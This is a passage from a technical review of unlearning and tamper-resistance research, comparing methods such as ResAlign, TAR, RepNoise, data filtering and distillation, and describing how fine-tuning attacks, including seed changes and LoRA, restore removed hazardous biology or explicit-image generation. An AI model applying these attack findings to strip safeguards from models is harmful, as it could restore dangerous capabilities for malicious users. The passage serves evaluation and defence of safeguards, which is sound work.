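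Li and colleagues also tried gradually making the data more explicit. They divided 200 training steps into four equal stages, two with harmless pictures, then one with the milder half of the explicit set and one with the whole set. The IP rose substantially only in the last stage. An adversary therefore seems to need many explicit pictures to undo ResAlign, but those are not hard to find.

It is unclear how much of the harm that returns after fine-tuning was still hidden in the model and how much was newly learned. An image generator that has learned to draw people from harmless pictures may need only a few explicit ones to learn nudity, even if it has never seen any before. Li and colleagues did not compare ResAlign with a generator trained without explicit pictures.

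### Comparison with a model that never saw the data

A researcher could settle such questions by comparing two models with the same architecture and otherwise similar training, one that learned the harmful material and then unlearned it, and one that never saw it. The researcher fine-tunes both on the same harmful data and counts the steps each needs to reach a given level of harm. If the unlearned model needs fewer steps, unlearning hasn't removed everything the model learned from the material. If both need the same number, the knowledge is effectively missing, and any remaining danger comes from the model's ability to learn.

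Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran this comparison with small language models of 100 million parameters. They trained a "reference" model on English and Korean text and an "oracle" on the English text alone. They then trained the reference model to imitate the oracle in both languages until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. They also trained a third model, starting from random parameters, to imitate the oracle in the same way.

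Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps, using several learning rates and keeping the adversary's best result at each point. The model that had started as the reference model learned Korean much faster than the oracle, but the one that had started from random parameters learned at about the oracle's speed. The same thing happened when multiplication and division were the skills to remove and addition and subtraction the skills to keep.

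This is strong evidence for leftover knowledge. All three models had almost the same outputs before relearning, so the difference in speed must come from what their parameters still contained. A general ability to learn cannot explain it, because the oracle could learn too and still took longer. But these models are very small, and a larger oracle might learn Korean so quickly that the difference would hardly matter to an adversary.

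The experiment also shows a limit of any objective based only on a model's current outputs. Matching the outputs of a model that never saw the data is about the best result such an objective could achieve, and it did not prevent fast relearning. ResAlign and TAR do not have this limit because they measure harm after simulated fine-tuning, when the difference between the models appears. The result therefore supports minimising harm after simulated fine-tuning at least as much as it supports training a new model from scratch.

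Henderson and colleagues' blocked model met an even stricter standard, because they compared it with random parameters, which lack general ability as well as harmful knowledge. Their small demonstration hardly shows that simulation would work at scale, but it is a counterexample to the claim that only missing knowledge can be safe.

Developers rarely make this comparison because they seldom have the second model, and if they had it, they could simply release it. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) has the same problem with a related measure. It takes slightly altered examples from the forget set and divides the probability that the unlearned model labels them correctly by the same probability for a retrained model. The ideal ratio is 1, but because the retrained model is usually unavailable, the proposed method only lowers the first probability. This could make the unlearned model worse at the task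 than a model that had never seen the data. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) scores how strongly a model resists relearning, which would supply one of the two measurements the comparison needs.

### Filtering the training data

The direct way to ensure that a model lacks some knowledge is to remove it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone build a weapon. They found that a fairly crude filter was enough, without the precise filtering that Lee and colleagues had called impractical at the scale of modern training sets.

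The filter works in two stages:

1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms passes straight through, as about 92% of them do.
2. A small text classifier examines the rest and removes those it judges hazardous.

The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the language model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and discarded every document flagged by the key terms, between 8% and 9.4% of the total.

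O'Brien and colleagues then trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the WMDP biology questions, with no apparent loss of ability outside biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, so the researchers first removed those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options together, on which the filtered models scored no better than chance.

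#### Resistance to fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the hazardous documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The models resisted throughout, and the team estimates that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best methods applied after training. One of those methods was circuit breaking, which pushes a model's activations on hazardous text at right angles to their original direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

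This in effect repeats the comparison with a never-trained model, using models almost 70 times as large as Lee and colleagues' and more realistic knowledge. Circuit breaking clearly fails this test. The filtered models are also evidence against the strongest form of the adaptability argument, at least for detailed scientific facts. A model with billions of parameters and good general training did not learn the missing biology from a few examples, or even from thousands of documents.

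The experiment did not include methods that simulate fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate, and because earlier evaluations had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged other abilities. They describe one of their baselines as similar to TAR, but its adversary alters the model's activations during training instead of its parameters, so the comparison is informative but indirect. They have released both the filtered and the unfiltered models, so someone could apply TAR, or CIR with MCU, to the unfiltered one and see how close it comes to the filtered ones.

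#### How much protection this is

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. That cost may overstate the difficulty for an adversary, who could collect published papers and would not need the questions.

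The models were also weak for their size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP biology. A more capable filtered model might learn the missing facts faster or work them out from related ones. The researchers leave the effect of scale to later work.

Filtering seems to suit some kinds of harm better than others. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data, and the resulting models sometimes resisted harmful prompts less well than models trained on all of it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned one group's filtered models and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better either. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, which need no special knowledge. If so, Yi and colleagues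 are right about the tendency to comply, which their experiment tested, but not about all harmful knowledge.

### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer who has already trained a model can use filtering only by training it again. Lee and colleagues propose distillation as a way to get some of the same benefit from the existing model. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher has unlearned Korean, its outputs contain almost no Korean, even though its parameters still hold hidden knowledge of the language. A student that starts with random parameters learns only from those outputs, so it does not acquire the hidden knowledge.

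They applied this to three unlearning methods: GradDiff, RMU and one that maximises the entropy of the model's predictions on the forget set. In each case the student relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than its teacher, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The student's resistance to relearning still depended on how well the teacher had unlearned. In the arithmetic test, the RMU teacher kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, against 80% for the entropy method, and still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division right, against 1.3%. The RMU student was also less resistant to relearning.

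Distillation needs far less labelling than filtering does. The developer has to label less than 0.01% of the training data for the unlearning step and can distil on unlabelled text. But training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. In this method, UNDO, the student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

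where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new model, and α, which is separate from the step size in CTRAP, sets the amount of damage. With β = 0.1, as in most of their tests, an α of 0.6 keeps 40% of each parameter's value and adds noise at 6% of the usual scale. More damage removes more of the hidden knowledge but takes longer to repair.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. It also improved resistance on WMDP and did better than RepNoise and SAM. If the same proportion held for Stable Diffusion, which took 150,000 GPU hours to retrain, UNDO would need at least 90,000, whereas ResAlign needs about one GPU hour. This computation matters less to a company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, because it only has to add an unlearning step beforehand.

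A later result suggests that the student may not need so much damage. Wang and colleagues switched off selected neurons in a model that answers questions about pictures, then retrained part of it by distillation. When they fine-tuned it on 20% of the forgotten visual data, accuracy on the forgotten questions rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%. They had no model never trained on that data for comparison, so it is hard to say whether the knowledge was gone. Still, the result gives some reason to think that targeted damage could replace UNDO's noise and require much less compute.

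### Facts in the prompt

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, even though it had failed against fine-tuning, so each method partly makes up for the other's weakness. But no model they tested, including those with both protections, withstood an adversary who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstracts.

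This gap is real for models that can search the web, but it is smaller than it looks. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can find the right paper could also read it, so the model may add little. A company that keeps its weights private could even make use of the gap by giving trusted biologists a database that other customers cannot search.

### Users who mean no harm

The argument from adaptability and the experiments on harmful data both concern people who train on harmful material, but many people fine-tune models for other reasons. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, warn that cheap fine-tuning will help malicious users, but they also list its benefits. Volunteers can adapt a language model to a minority language that its developer would never support, and academics can study how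 models learn without paying to train one.

The claim that resilience is impossible is much weaker for these users. A model cannot learn a harmful task from data that contains nothing harmful, so if fine-tuning on such data brings harm back, the harm must come largely from what the model already knew. Better unlearning could in principle prevent all of it. A method that fails after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on explicit pictures may therefore still work fully for someone fine-tuning a model to produce pictures of a dog.

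Li and colleagues defend ResAlign partly on these grounds and state that harmless fine-tuning dominates in practice. They give no figures, and the damage each user can do also matters. One person who restores a model's knowledge of weapons could do more damage than thousands who accidentally restore nudity. For hazardous biology, the filtered model is the better standard. For an image generator that people mostly use to draw pets and friends, ResAlign's protection against accidentally restoring harmful content is worth having, even though a determined user can remove it.

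## Does protection carry over to fine-tuning that was not simulated?

ResAlign and TAR can simulate only a few of the datasets, learning rates and techniques that later users will choose, so their usefulness depends largely on whether the protection extends to fine-tuning that was not simulated. Supporters of simulation expect it to if the simulated runs are varied enough, but critics doubt it.

A short calculation shows what a sample can guarantee. Let $c$ be one fine-tuning run, with its data and configuration, and $h(c)$ the harm afterwards on a measure that cannot be negative, such as the inappropriate rate (IP). The developer draws runs from a distribution π, and users' runs follow another distribution, $Q$. If no run is more than $w$ times as common among users as in the simulation, then

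$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim Q}[h(c)] \;\le\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi}[h(c)].$$

Suppose the developer simulates LoRA half the time and full fine-tuning the other half, while users choose LoRA 90% of the time and otherwise make the same choices. Then $w$ is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the users' average harm is at most 1.8 times the simulated average. But if users adopt a technique that the developer never simulated, no finite $w$ exists and the bound no longer applies. Protection then depends on how closely the new technique resembles the simulated ones, which only experiments can show. The bound also covers only average harm, and an adversary can search for the single most damaging run.

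### ResAlign with unfamiliar techniques and settings

Li and colleagues tested ResAlign with four ways of teaching an image model a new subject or style. Their simulation included LoRA and the loss used by DreamBooth, which learns a subject from a few pictures. It did not include CustomDiffusion, which trains only part of the cross-attention layers, or SVDiff, which adjusts only the singular values of the weight matrices (how strongly each matrix stretches its input in certain directions).

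| Technique and data | Simulated? | IP, original model | IP, ResAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth, pictures of one dog | Yes | 0.3645 | 0.0021 |
| LoRA, Pokémon pictures | Yes | 0.3269 | 0.0032 |
| CustomDiffusion, ArtBench paintings | No | 0.3416 | 0.0011 |
| SVDiff, photographs of faces | No | 0.3244 | 0.0050 |

ResAlign did about as well with the techniques that were not simulated as with those that were. However, these may be mild tests, because CustomDiffusion and SVDiff change few parameters and the datasets are narrow. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, a ResAlign model had an IP of 0.036 after fine-tuning with SVDiff, about seven times the value in the table, probably because the fine-tuning data were different. Li and colleagues did not run these four tests on any other unlearning method, so a method without simulation might have done nearly as well.

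The simulated runs used learning rates up to $10^{-4}$. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model with LoRA at five and ten times that rate, its IP on DiffusionDB was 0.053 and 0.059, within the range of 0.043 to 0.069 they found at lower rates. On DreamBench++, the highest fixed rate gave the highest IP, but it was only 0.018. These results are good evidence that the protection doesn't depend on a narrow range of learning rates, at least for harmless data.

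The tests with different optimisers provide less evidence, because Li and colleagues had already simulated SGD and Adam, and the third, AdamW, is a close variant of Adam. SGD gave the lowest IP on DiffusionDB (0.0118), but at the same learning rate it usually changes the parameters much less than Adam does, so the model may have learned little. Adam's DiffusionDB figure (0.0687) is identical to the main result for full fine-tuning, although these tests used LoRA and the corresponding DreamBench++ figures differ more than tenfold. One of the two DiffusionDB figures may be a copying error.

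More impressively, ResAlign's IP stayed low when Li and colleagues extended harmless fine-tuning to 500 steps, although no simulated run exceeded 30. This eases the worry that short simulated runs end before most of the harm appears. ResAlign also had low IPs on other image models, but Li and colleagues ran the method afresh on each one, so those results are not evidence of this kind of transfer.

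### Overfitting to the simulated runs

The clearest evidence of overfitting comes from Li and colleagues, who varied which techniques they simulated. They then fine-tuned each model with those techniques and two others, SVDiff and LyCORIS (a family of methods related to LoRA). The table gives the IP after fine-tuning.

| Simulated techniques | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LyCORIS | SVDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
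| Full fine-tuning only | 0.028 | 0.084 | 0.074 | 0.043 |
| LoRA only | 0.096 | 0.045 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Both | 0.030 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.036 |

When Li and colleagues simulated only LoRA, the IP after full fine-tuning was 0.096, more than three times the 0.030 they measured when they simulated both techniques. When they simulated only full fine-tuning, LoRA raised the IP to 0.084. A developer who simulates one technique therefore cannot assume that the model will resist another equally well, even when both train on the same kind of data.

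Some protection carried over. Even ResAlign's IP of 0.096 is well below ESD's IP after harmless fine-tuning on either main dataset (0.1661 and 0.2209), though part of that gap comes from ResAlign's lower IP at release.

Li and colleagues conclude that simulating both full fine-tuning and LoRA improves results on those techniques and on new ones. Their figures support only the claim about new ones. The mixed simulation gave a slightly higher IP than simulating only the technique being tested, both for full fine-tuning (0.030 against 0.028) and for LoRA (0.051 against 0.045). This suggests that mixing slightly weakens protection against each, if the differences are real. For LyCORIS and SVDiff, which were not simulated, the mixed simulation gave the lowest IP, but by only 0.015 and 0.007. Because ResAlign's IP can change by about 0.03 between similar settings, these gains are encouraging but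 far from secure.

A preliminary experiment supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues added several more techniques to the simulation, including LyCORIS, SVDiff and CustomDiffusion, and tested the resulting model with DoRA, another technique related to LoRA, on DiffusionDB. The IP fell from 0.069 to 0.048. The simulation included several techniques related to DoRA, though not DoRA itself, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer.

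### Overlap between simulation and test data

ResAlign's simulated runs also used DiffusionDB, though with separate samples, so the test on that dataset mostly shows that ResAlign can handle new examples of a familiar kind. This overlap doesn't seem to explain ResAlign's lead. If it were the main reason, the lead should have been larger on DiffusionDB than on DreamBench++, which the simulation did not use. Instead, the lead was smaller on DiffusionDB, where ResAlign's IP was 31% of ESD's and 23% of AdvUnlearn's, compared with 11% and 18% on DreamBench++.

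ResAlign kept a lower IP than its rivals when Li and colleagues mixed explicit pictures into the fine-tuning data. However, its simulated data had included pictures made from explicit prompts, and most rivals had no such preparation. The result is evidence that simulating harmful fine-tuning helps protect a model from further harmful fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether simulating harmless fine-tuning would also help.

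The choice of test run can also put a competing method at a disadvantage. The unlearning in AdvUnlearn's released model is in the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, but the standard fine-tuning script trains only the part that predicts noise. Li and colleagues also trained the text encoder to find AdvUnlearn's worst case. This is a sensible test of what fine-tuning can undo, but someone who used the script unchanged might keep much more of AdvUnlearn's protection than Li and colleagues found.

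### TAR's weak spots

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR, their method for language models, is similarly sensitive to the attacks it simulates. TAR resisted most of their attacks, but they say this sensitivity made its robustness vary against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA, and against some learning rates outside the simulated range.

Tamirisa and colleagues also show that a developer can repair a weakness after finding it. An early version of TAR failed against two-stage attacks, which its simulation did not include. These attacks raised average accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, to 58.7%. After a short version of the attacks was added to the simulation, the average for the longer test attacks fell to 29.7%.

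Adding one missing kind of run to the simulation also seems to have given some protection against other kinds of attack, as supporters of simulation would predict. Average accuracy over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Only two of the 26 were two-stage attacks, so accuracy after the other 24 must have fallen by about eight points on average.

The same history makes TAR's main results harder to interpret. Tamirisa and colleagues fixed many of their test attacks early but added others when they found ways to break intermediate versions of the method. This is a good way to develop a defence, but attacks that guided its design can't show how it handles unforeseen ones, so someone else has to choose the attacks for that test.

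### An independent re-evaluation

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this for TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first circulated in December 2024. They used the developers' released models and considered only fine-tuning attacks, which the developers claim both methods resist. TAR simulates fine-tuning, but RepNoise does not, so the comparison covers both kinds of defence.

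The smallest change Qi and colleagues made was to repeat the original attacks with different random seeds, which alter the order of the training examples. In the original TAR paper, two of these three attacks failed completely and the third raised biology accuracy only to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with the developers' code, and the most successful run of each raised accuracy above 60%, not far below that of the undefended model. The original results lay within the range of the repeated runs, so they were reproducible, but they were well below the worst case.

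RepNoise had the same problem. Its developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the training data, the most successful of five runs made the model about as harmful as the undefended one at two of the three learning rates.

Other modest changes had similar effects. Attacks on both models became more consistent when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' custom training code with a widely used program. After a further small configuration change, an attack that had sometimes failed against TAR succeeded reliably. Fine-tuning with LoRA also undid most of TAR's protection, as the original paper had reported without emphasis.

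Qi and colleagues offer an explanation for TAR's fragility. In the attacks that failed, the first training steps produced very large gradients and a sudden rise in the loss, so the attack may have damaged the model before it could recover any knowledge. With more stable training, the loss fell smoothly. If so, the high loss that Tamirisa and colleagues observed throughout a 1,000-step attack came partly from a failed training run and not from knowledge that was hard to recover. This would also explain why TAR's model does badly on unrelated subjects after an unsuccessful attack.

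Harmless data could remove the protection as well. Fine-tuning on TAR's retain set restored most of the model's accuracy on biology, and fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. TAR had held up much better in two other tests with harmless data. Its accuracy hardly changed after fine-tuning on economics texts, and averaged 30% after fine-tuning on six ordinary language tasks. The retain set in Qi and colleagues' test came from the biosecurity part of TAR's training, so its closeness to the hazardous material may explain the difference. Tamirisa and colleagues also used a much lower learning rate for the economics texts.

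Relatives of RMU kept their protection after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles similar to their retain set. It seemed plausible that training a model to preserve its behaviour on some text makes later fine-tuning on that text safe. TAR's failure weakens this explanation, because TAR was also trained to preserve its behaviour on the text that later removed its protection.

Qi and colleagues also criticise averaging across attacks. Of the 28 biosecurity attacks in the original evaluation, 20 applied the same basic technique to the same dataset with different settings, and the main results gave the mean over all 28. A defence can fail completely against several attacks and still have a low mean. For example, the 35.2% in the revised results could arise if 21 of 26 attacks left accuracy at 28% and the other five raised it to about 65%. Such a defence would usually stop someone who tried one attack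 at random, but someone who tried them all would reach about 65%.

The original paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but in a re-evaluation, Qi and colleagues could break the defence by repeating some of the attacks that paper had reported. They say such defences may still make attacks harder or protect against harmless fine-tuning, but they advise making narrower claims. They compare this to the rating of safes, where a certificate may promise only that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

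### The reply from TAR's developers

In a revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps varies with the order of the data. They traced the discrepancy to a fault in the data-loading software, which had replaced their random seeds with a default one. As a result, the test attacks used only data orders that also occurred during TAR's training.

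This may be an extreme case of overfitting to the simulation. The developers varied the optimiser, the learning rate and much else between attacks, but one detail that nobody had thought to vary was the same in training and testing. Alternatively, the default order may have happened to suit TAR, and simulating it made no difference. Either way, a test that varies many settings can still miss a condition that affects the result.

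Tamirisa and colleagues maintain that TAR is consistent across data orders up to 500 steps for nearly all their attacks, but they now claim resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands. This would still be substantial transfer to longer runs, since the simulated attacks lasted only 64 steps. However, correcting the seeds does not address the finding about more stable training, and the revised results are still averages, now over three seeds for each attack.

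The reply also covers a weakness that appeared without fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues had found that the first released model scored above 45% on biology, instead of near 25%, when they changed the prompt format and read its full answers. Tamirisa and colleagues found a good deal of hazardous material in their retain data, removed it and trained a new model. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the new model no longer had this weakness, but found it overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

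### Benchmarks for tamper resistance

More recent work tries to standardise such tests, so that developers no longer choose both the defence and the attacks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 openly released language models against nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning, harmful fine-tuning and direct changes to a model's internal representations. For each model and attack, it ran an automated search over 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result.

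They accepted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, the search could select a badly damaged model that agreed to harmful requests but could give little useful help with them. The condition matters particularly for TAR, because an attack that merely breaks the model does not count as a success.

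All 21 models, including five with added defences, one of which was the released version of TAR, failed against at least one attack. Each model's highest score was above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rates how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues conclude that current defences largely fail when an attacker can search for a good configuration.

This is strong evidence against relying on a few fixed attacks, but it has limited relevance to unlearning. The tests measured whether models refuse harmful requests, not whether they recover erased knowledge, and TAR's developers had reported only a small improvement in refusal. The worst result may also come from an attack that changes internal representations. TAR does not simulate such attacks, and its developers do not claim that it resists them.

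Hossain and colleagues also cite Casper and colleagues' review of defences against tampering. Developers often reported that their defences resisted thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while tests by other groups supported only several hundred. TAR's history follows this pattern closely.

Another benchmark, *TamperTest*, measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning, not just before and after. Its first tests also exposed failures in existing defences. This matters for transfer because a defence could hold for the length of the simulated runs and fail soon afterwards, or recovery could peak and then decline before the final measurement.

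### What would settle the question

The evidence for ResAlign is more encouraging than the evidence for TAR, but the tests were very different. Li and colleagues mostly examined harmless fine-tuning and chose the tests themselves, whereas Qi and colleagues looked for the worst case and had no stake in either method they examined. ResAlign might do well in a comparable test of harmless fine-tuning, and another group could run one because Li and colleagues have released their code and models.

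A test of whether protection carries over should hold out whole families of fine-tuning, not just new examples or settings within a familiar family. An outside group could choose the techniques, losses, optimisers and types of data after the developer has fixed the model's parameters. DoRA would be a weak choice for a model trained against LoRA, because the two are similar. The group should repeat every run with several seeds and report both the average result, which is more relevant to ordinary users, and the worst, which is more relevant to adversaries.

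A second experiment would vary the number of fine-tuning families simulated. The developer could train separate models against one, two, four and eight families, then plot the harm that each held-out family restores. Every model would need the same total number of simulated runs, or extra computation could explain any improvement. ResAlign's comparison of one, three and five runs per update does not test this variation, because every version drew from the same pool. The comparison of one technique with two comes closer, but two points are too few to show a trend.

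The plot should also include methods that do not simulate fine-tuning, such as RECE for image generators or the combination of CIR and MCU for language models. If harm on the held-out families kept falling as the simulation became more varied, and ended below the level of those methods, developers would have good reason to make the simulation more varied. If harm stopped falling while still above that level, simulation would mainly protect against the runs developers had thought to include.

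## How regained harm should be measured, and what resistance costs

Researchers can judge a model's resistance to fine-tuning by its final harm or by its regained harm, which is the increase from its level before fine-tuning. These measures can rank two methods in opposite orders. In Li and colleagues' tests on DiffusionDB, fine-tuning raised ESD's inappropriate rate from 0.068 to 0.221 and LCFDSD-LT's from 0.183 to 0.283. LCFDSD-LT regained less harm (0.10 against 0.15) but still generated unsafe images more often after fine-tuning.

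LCFDSD-LT also had less harm left to regain. If the original model's IP of 0.360 is a rough ceiling, ESD's IP could rise by 0.292 and LCFDSD-LT's by only 0.177. ESD lost 52% of its original reduction and LCFDSD-LT lost 57%, so this share ranks the two methods in the same order as their final IP. But the share is unreliable for methods that removed little harm. If unlearning lowers IP only from 0.36 to 0.35, a rise of 0.005 erases half the reduction.

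The final level matters most to someone choosing a model to release, because it describes what users will see. The rise is more useful for studying how well a method's changes survive, but a method that removes no harmful knowledge can still score well on it. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B, a language model, without trying to remove any knowledge. Its accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions was 56.2%, close to the original's 58.3%, and fell to 53.5% after fine-tuning on the retain set, so its regained harm was −2.7 points. Their own unlearning method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), scored worse, at −1.2 points, although it had lowered accuracy to 42.9% and kept it low after fine-tuning.

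A low and stable level of harm means little without a measure of ordinary ability, because a broken model can also achieve it. Chen and colleagues measure forgetting on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, by extraction strength, which is high when the model can complete an answer word for word from a short beginning. When they pruned 3% of the weights in a small Llama model's MLP modules, choosing mainly the largest weights, extraction strength was 0.033 both before and after fine-tuning. But the model's utility, a combined score for nine tests of what it should have kept, was zero.

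### Comparing models from the same starting point

Differences in starting accuracy can also exaggerate a real advantage. Xiao and colleagues tested MLP Breaking with CIR on cybersecurity, with and without MCU, their minor-component method. Relearning raised accuracy by 17.0 points without MCU, from 20.2%, and by 5.7 points with it, from 25.9%. About half of that 11.3-point difference came from the starting levels. The first five points or so of the larger rise only brought the model back to the 25% expected from guessing.

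Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared models with nearly equal accuracy before the attack. They ran both methods until the loss on Wikipedia text reached the same limit and saved the model after every pass over the data. They then attacked each saved model and picked pairs with almost the same starting accuracy.

| Questions and method | Unlearning steps | Before attack (%) | After attack (%) |
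|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: without MCU | 96 | 23.6 | 38.9 |
| Cybersecurity: with MCU | 208 | 23.9 | 32.6 |
| Biology: without MCU | 154 | 23.2 | 29.6 |
| Biology: with MCU | 231 | 22.8 | 25.4 |

MCU still does better, by 6.3 points on cybersecurity and 4.2 on biology. This is better evidence than the difference in how much accuracy rose, because the starting accuracies are nearly equal. But it does not completely isolate the effect of MCU, because the models with MCU took 1.5 to just over 2 times as many unlearning steps, and a multiple-choice test cannot measure how deeply a model has unlearned when its accuracy is near 25%.

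Models that forget equally can still differ in ordinary ability, so Chen and colleagues matched models on utility instead. They varied the strength of RMU and FRP on TOFU and found that, within the same band of utility, RMU regained between 1.9 and 4.9 times as much as FRP. A researcher with enough checkpoints could match models on both forgetting and utility.

### Held-out relearning tests

If a model correctly answers questions about forgotten facts after being fine-tuned on those same facts, it may have recovered old knowledge or learned the answers afresh. To separate these possibilities, Xiao and colleagues use a test that Deeb and Roger proposed in October 2024. They fine-tune the model on 80% of the forgotten facts and ask it about the other 20%. If the training facts contain no information about the tested ones, the model can answer correctly only by guessing or by using knowledge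 it still had.

The test depends on that separation, so it suits a list of historical events and their dates, where knowing one date is little help in working out another. Biology questions overlap more, so Xiao and colleagues used a version of WMDP with duplicates removed. They also used the highest accuracy during the attack, smoothed over several passes, so that running an attack too long would not make it look weaker. According to Xiao and colleagues, Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88% for leading methods of the time, which suggests that those methods had mostly hidden the knowledge.

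A held-out test measures only the knowledge left in a model after unlearning. An adversary can also teach the model hazardous facts it never knew, so evaluations still need to measure the final level of harm on the full task.

The test is also harder to apply to nudity, because explicit pictures have too much in common. It would work better with separate identities. A researcher could erase 100 celebrities from a model, fine-tune it on pictures of 80 of them and check whether it generates the other 20 again.

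### The forget-retain alignment gap

Attacking every checkpoint takes time, so some researchers look for a measure of the weights that predicts how an attack will turn out. One candidate is the distance between the original and unlearned parameters, on the theory that harm is harder to restore when the parameters have moved further. Chen and colleagues object that distance ignores which weights changed. Their noisy Qwen model had moved almost as far as the FRP model without forgetting much.

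Their alternative, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG), gives each weight two scores. Let $W_{ij}$ be an original weight that multiplies input $j$, and let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the typical sizes of that input on forget and retain text. The scores are

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f + \epsilon},$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. $F_{ij}$ is high for a large weight whose input is much more active on forget text, and $R_{ij}$ is high in the opposite case. If $D_{ij}$ is the square of the change that unlearning made to the weight, then

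$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D).$$

Each cosine measures how closely the pattern of scores, taken as one long list, matches the pattern of changes. FRAG is high when unlearning mainly changed the weights that matter for the forget set. Random noise changes these weights and the others equally, so the two cosines nearly cancel.

The measure should predict resistance because the gradient for $W_{ij}$ is proportional to input $j$. If that input is near zero on retain text, fine-tuning on such text will hardly change the weight, and any unlearning made by changing that weight will survive. The argument is weaker when the fine-tuning data includes the forget set, which activates the same inputs.

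FRAG takes about 25 seconds to compute for a one-billion-parameter model, compared with about 30 minutes for the shortest attack. Chen and colleagues tested its predictions on 30 unlearned models, which they fine-tuned on the forget and retain sets together. They report that the rise in extraction strength had a rank correlation of −0.78 with FRAG and −0.36 with distance, where −1 would be perfect prediction. Without the FRP models, which FRAG might favour because FRAG and FRP rest on the same idea, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

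The figures Chen and colleagues print for individual models do not support such a strong correlation for FRAG. With FRP excluded, these figures reproduce the reported correlations for distance at both model sizes, but for FRAG they give only about −0.3 at each size, compared with the reported −0.85 and −0.71. Rounding is too small to explain the gap, so the calculation needs checking.

FRAG's success also comes mainly from separating pruning, which sets selected weights to zero, from methods that change many weights slightly. It ranks methods within the second group poorly. RMU regained more than NPO in all six comparisons on TOFU, so it should have had the lower FRAG, but its reported value was higher in five and equal in the sixth. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG ranks such methods only coarsely. A developer might use it to choose which models to attack first, but would still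 need to run the attacks.

### Weak tests and misleading rankings

The ranking of methods can depend heavily on the fine-tuning setup. Chen and colleagues used three methods to unlearn a tenth of TOFU from a one-billion-parameter Llama model, then varied the fine-tuning data, the optimiser and the number of passes. The table gives extraction strength after fine-tuning. The reference model learned only the part of TOFU that the other models were meant to keep. Unless otherwise noted, the runs used one pass and AdamW with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

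| Fine-tuning | Reference | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| Retain set | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.097 | 0.099 |
| Forget set | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| Both sets | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| Both sets, ten passes | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |
| Both sets, SGD at $10^{-4}$ | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
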